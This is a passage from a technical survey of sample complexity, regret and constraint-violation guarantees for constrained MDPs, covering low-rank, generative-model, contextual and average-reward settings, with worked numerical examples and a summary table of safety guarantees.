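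up to logarithms. For d = 10, H = 20, γ = 1 and ε = 1, the limit is about 0.00003. To guarantee such a small ω through the bound εH² from the model error, the transition probabilities would have to be right to within about 10⁻⁷. The number of queries is of order $d^2H^{14}/(\varepsilon^3\gamma^6)$, which is more than 10²⁰ for the same values. The theorem shows that the problem is solvable in principle, but it gives no useful assurance for features with an error of 1%.

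Without a simulator, even the unconstrained problem is difficult. Tian and colleagues know of only one method that learns online from a reasonable amount of data under $q_\pi$-realisability, and it is computationally inefficient.

### When a simulator can start anywhere

With a generative model, the agent can query any state-action pair, even one it has never reached. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* keeps the linear CMDP assumption and uses this access to avoid exploration. Before learning starts, the agent chooses about d state-action pairs whose features cover all directions well, and samples the same number of next states from each.

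It then repeatedly uses the stored samples to find a nearly optimal policy for the reward r + Yg, estimate that policy's utility with a separate regression, and update Y. At the end it returns a policy drawn at random from those it has found.

The second regression is necessary because the first controls only the error in the combined value. Suppose Y = 1, and a policy's reward value is 5 and its utility value is 6. Estimates of 7 and 4 have the correct sum of 11, but the utility estimate is wrong by 2. Methods that estimate a transition model avoid this problem because an accurate model gives accurate values for both signals.

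In the online setting, Ghosh and colleagues handled the problem in 2022 with a bound that covers all their softmax policies at once, which made their bonus larger. Separate evaluation avoids this increase. The paper suggests that it might also help online methods but does not prove it.

The numbers of samples are of order

$$\frac{d^2H^4}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{for relaxed feasibility and}\quad \frac{d^2H^6}{\varepsilon^2\gamma^2}\ \text{for strict feasibility.}$$

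With d = H = 10, γ = 0.5 and ε = 1, they are 1 million and 400 million. The paper conjectures that the only possible improvement is to reduce each power of H by one. Variance weighting achieves this in unconstrained MDPs, but it requires choosing the state-action pairs to suit the value function. In a CMDP the value function changes with Y, so the agent would need new pairs and new samples after every dual update.

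Learning in a simulator removes the problem of safe exploration because accidents there are harmless. But the guarantee of strict feasibility then applies only to the simulator. If the simulator omits the 1% chance of a breakdown, a policy whose utility over 20 steps is exactly 19 in the simulator can have a true utility of about 17.3.

### When the agent must learn the features

In a low-rank CMDP, the transition probabilities have the same product form as in a linear CMDP, but the agent does not know φ. It starts with a finite list of candidates, which must include the true φ. The bounds grow only with the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 14 for a million candidates.

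To tell candidate feature maps apart, the agent has to try actions that its current policy avoids. Suppose two maps differ only in how they describe braking hard. If the policy never brakes hard, both maps fit its data equally well. Existing methods therefore take random actions, which is a problem when some actions are dangerous.

In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the agent randomize each probing action with probability $k^{-p}$ in episode $k$. The agent fits a complete transition model to the data by maximum likelihood, computes bonuses from the learned features, plans with optimistic estimates of both reward and utility, and performs the usual dual update.

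They distinguish the return policy, which the agent computes, from the execution policy, which includes the random actions. The table shows how the regret and the cumulative violation depend on K.

| p | Chance of a random action in episode 1,000,000 | Bound for the return policies | Extra cost of the random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $K^{1/2}$ | $K$ |
| 1/8 | 18% | $K^{5/8}$ | $K^{7/8}$ |
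| 1/4 | 3% | $K^{3/4}$ | $K^{3/4}$ |

The √K bound in the first row therefore applies only to policies that the agent computes while all its probing actions are random. The best rate that includes the random actions is $K^{3/4}$. The bounds still do not count the complete trajectories that the agent needs to reach the states where it probes.

A second algorithm bounds the hard violation. In each episode it raises Y until a policy passes a pessimistic test on the utility. If none passes before Y reaches $K^{1/4}$, it deploys the last policy tried anyway. The hard violation of the return policies is of order √K and their regret of order $K^{3/4}$ when p = 0. With the random actions included, both are of order $K^{7/8}$ at best. The test applies to the policy before the agent adds the random actions, so passing it does not make the agent's behaviour safe. Zhou and colleagues say that their guarantees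 do not imply safety in each episode.

*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* needs less prior knowledge because its list of candidates contains only feature maps, not complete transition models. It scores a map by how well linear functions of the map's features predict the average of a test function over next states, and an optimiser searches for the test function the map predicts worst. Some test functions are hard to predict only because they are noisy. To avoid favouring these, the algorithm subtracts the best loss that any candidate map achieves on a second, independent data set.

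Its bounds on regret and cumulative violation are of order $K^{3/4}$, but they count only one of the 2H + 1 trajectories in each round. The other 2H trajectories (20 when H = 10) follow the previous policy up to some step and then take a random action. If these counted too, the violation could grow in proportion to K. The paper calls a √K rate with unknown features an open problem. Zhou and colleagues reach that rate for their return policies, but they use a list of complete models.

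Both papers claim to give the first guarantees of their kind, and both assume that the list of candidates contains the true one. The experiments in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* replace the search for the worst test function with a simpler method of learning features, and the theorem does not cover this method.

### When the environment changes with a visible context

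The abbreviation CMDP can also stand for contextual MDP, where the agent sees a context such as the weather before each episode, and the context determines the transition probabilities and rewards. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Characterization for Linear Contextual MDPs*, study two linear versions:

- In the first, the known features depend on the context w, and all contexts share the same unknown measures, so $P_h(s'\mid s,a,w)=\langle\phi_h(s,a,w),\mu_h(s')\rangle$.
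- In the second, all contexts share the known features, and the unknown measures depend on the context, so $P_h(s'\mid s,a,w)=\langle\phi_h(s,a),\mu_h(s',w)\rangle$.

The delivery robot fits the first version if it can see each morning which of the two towns it is in. The features are then the chances of a full and a low battery after each action, and these chances differ between the towns.

A state can have different values in different contexts, so old data no longer gives direct estimates of one value function. Deng and colleagues instead estimate the transition probabilities by maximum likelihood from a finite list of candidates, then plan separately for each context. They conclude that learning takes far fewer samples in the first version than in the second.

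These results concern only reward, so they give no safety guarantee. A constrained version would first have to specify whether the constraint applies in every context or only on average. A robot with a utility of 2 in one town and 1.6 in another meets a threshold of 1.8 on average if it visits both equally often, but it falls below the threshold every time it works in the second town.

### When the task never ends

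Some tasks, such as routing network traffic, have no natural episodes. In these tasks, the agent maximises its long-run average reward per step and must keep its long-run average utility per step at or above b. In *Achieving Sub-Linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP*, Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2023) study this problem under the linear CMDP assumption and bound the regret and the cumulative violation over T steps.

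They also assume that the best policy's average reward and utility do not depend on the starting state. This excludes permanent damage, because a robot that could break down beyond repair would have an average utility of zero from the broken state, whatever it could achieve from other states.

Their first algorithm searches jointly for a policy, its average reward and utility, and the weights of its Q-functions. Its regret and violation are of order √(d³T), but they know of no efficient way to solve this optimisation problem. The search covers only softmax policies with a single vector of d parameters, which keeps the covering number small. The best policy must belong to this class.

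The efficient alternative cuts the run into artificial episodes of H steps and applies their 2022 algorithm. The dynamics are the same at every step, so the agent can pool its data, and the learning error is of order H√(d³T). Each of the T/H episodes also adds a roughly constant loss, because the best long-run policy need not be best over H steps. Choosing $H=T^{1/4}/d^{3/4}$ balances these losses against the learning error and gives a total of order $(dT)^{3/4}$.

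Part of the violation arises because the agent lowers the utility threshold for each artificial episode. The best long-run policy may collect slightly less than Hb in utility over H steps. To keep that policy eligible, the agent lowers the threshold by the largest difference the starting state can make to total utility in the long run.

For d = 10 and T = 10⁸, the artificial episodes are about 18 steps long. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the effect of the starting state, the bound is about 5.6 million for the efficient method and about 320,000 for the inefficient one. The efficient method also needs a Slater policy with a known margin.

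A third algorithm is efficient, has regret of order √T, and can finish a long enough run with no cumulative violation. But its assumptions imply that the averages of every stationary policy, not just the best one, do not depend on the starting state.

Adding a constraint often worsens the known regret rates for average-reward tasks. *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives the example of model-free methods for finite state spaces, whose regret is of order $T^{1/2}$ without a constraint and $T^{5/6}$ with one. The $T^{3/4}$ rate of Ghosh and colleagues for linear CMDPs improves on $T^{5/6}$, since it also applies to finite CMDPs, which are a special case.

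### What remains of the safety guarantee

A guarantee about the constraint requires a bound on the error in the estimated utility, which is harder to obtain under weaker assumptions. The results above compensate in one of two ways. Some have the agent learn in a simulator and give a guarantee only for the final policy. Others let it learn in the real environment and bound its total violation, sometimes leaving out violations during part of its exploration.

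| Setting | What must still hold | Where the agent learns | Strongest guarantee on the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_\pi$-realisable | All Q-functions nearly linear in known features | Simulator that restarts from visited states | The returned policy is safe if ω is tiny |
| Linear, generative model | Exact, known features | Simulator that starts anywhere | The returned policy is safe |
| Low-rank | The truth is on a finite list | Environment with extra probing | Hard violation of order √K for return policies, $K^{7/8}$ with random actions |
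| Linear, average reward | Exact, known features and no permanent damage | One continuous run | Cumulative violation of order $(dT)^{3/4}$, or zero under stronger assumptions |

None of these methods guarantees that every policy the agent uses while learning in the real environment is safe. The algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues gives this guarantee for large state spaces, but it needs exact, known features and a known safe policy. A designer who is unsure of the features can still use a trusted policy as a fallback, since its safety does not depend on them, but the pessimistic test used to determine when to leave that policy does depend on the features.
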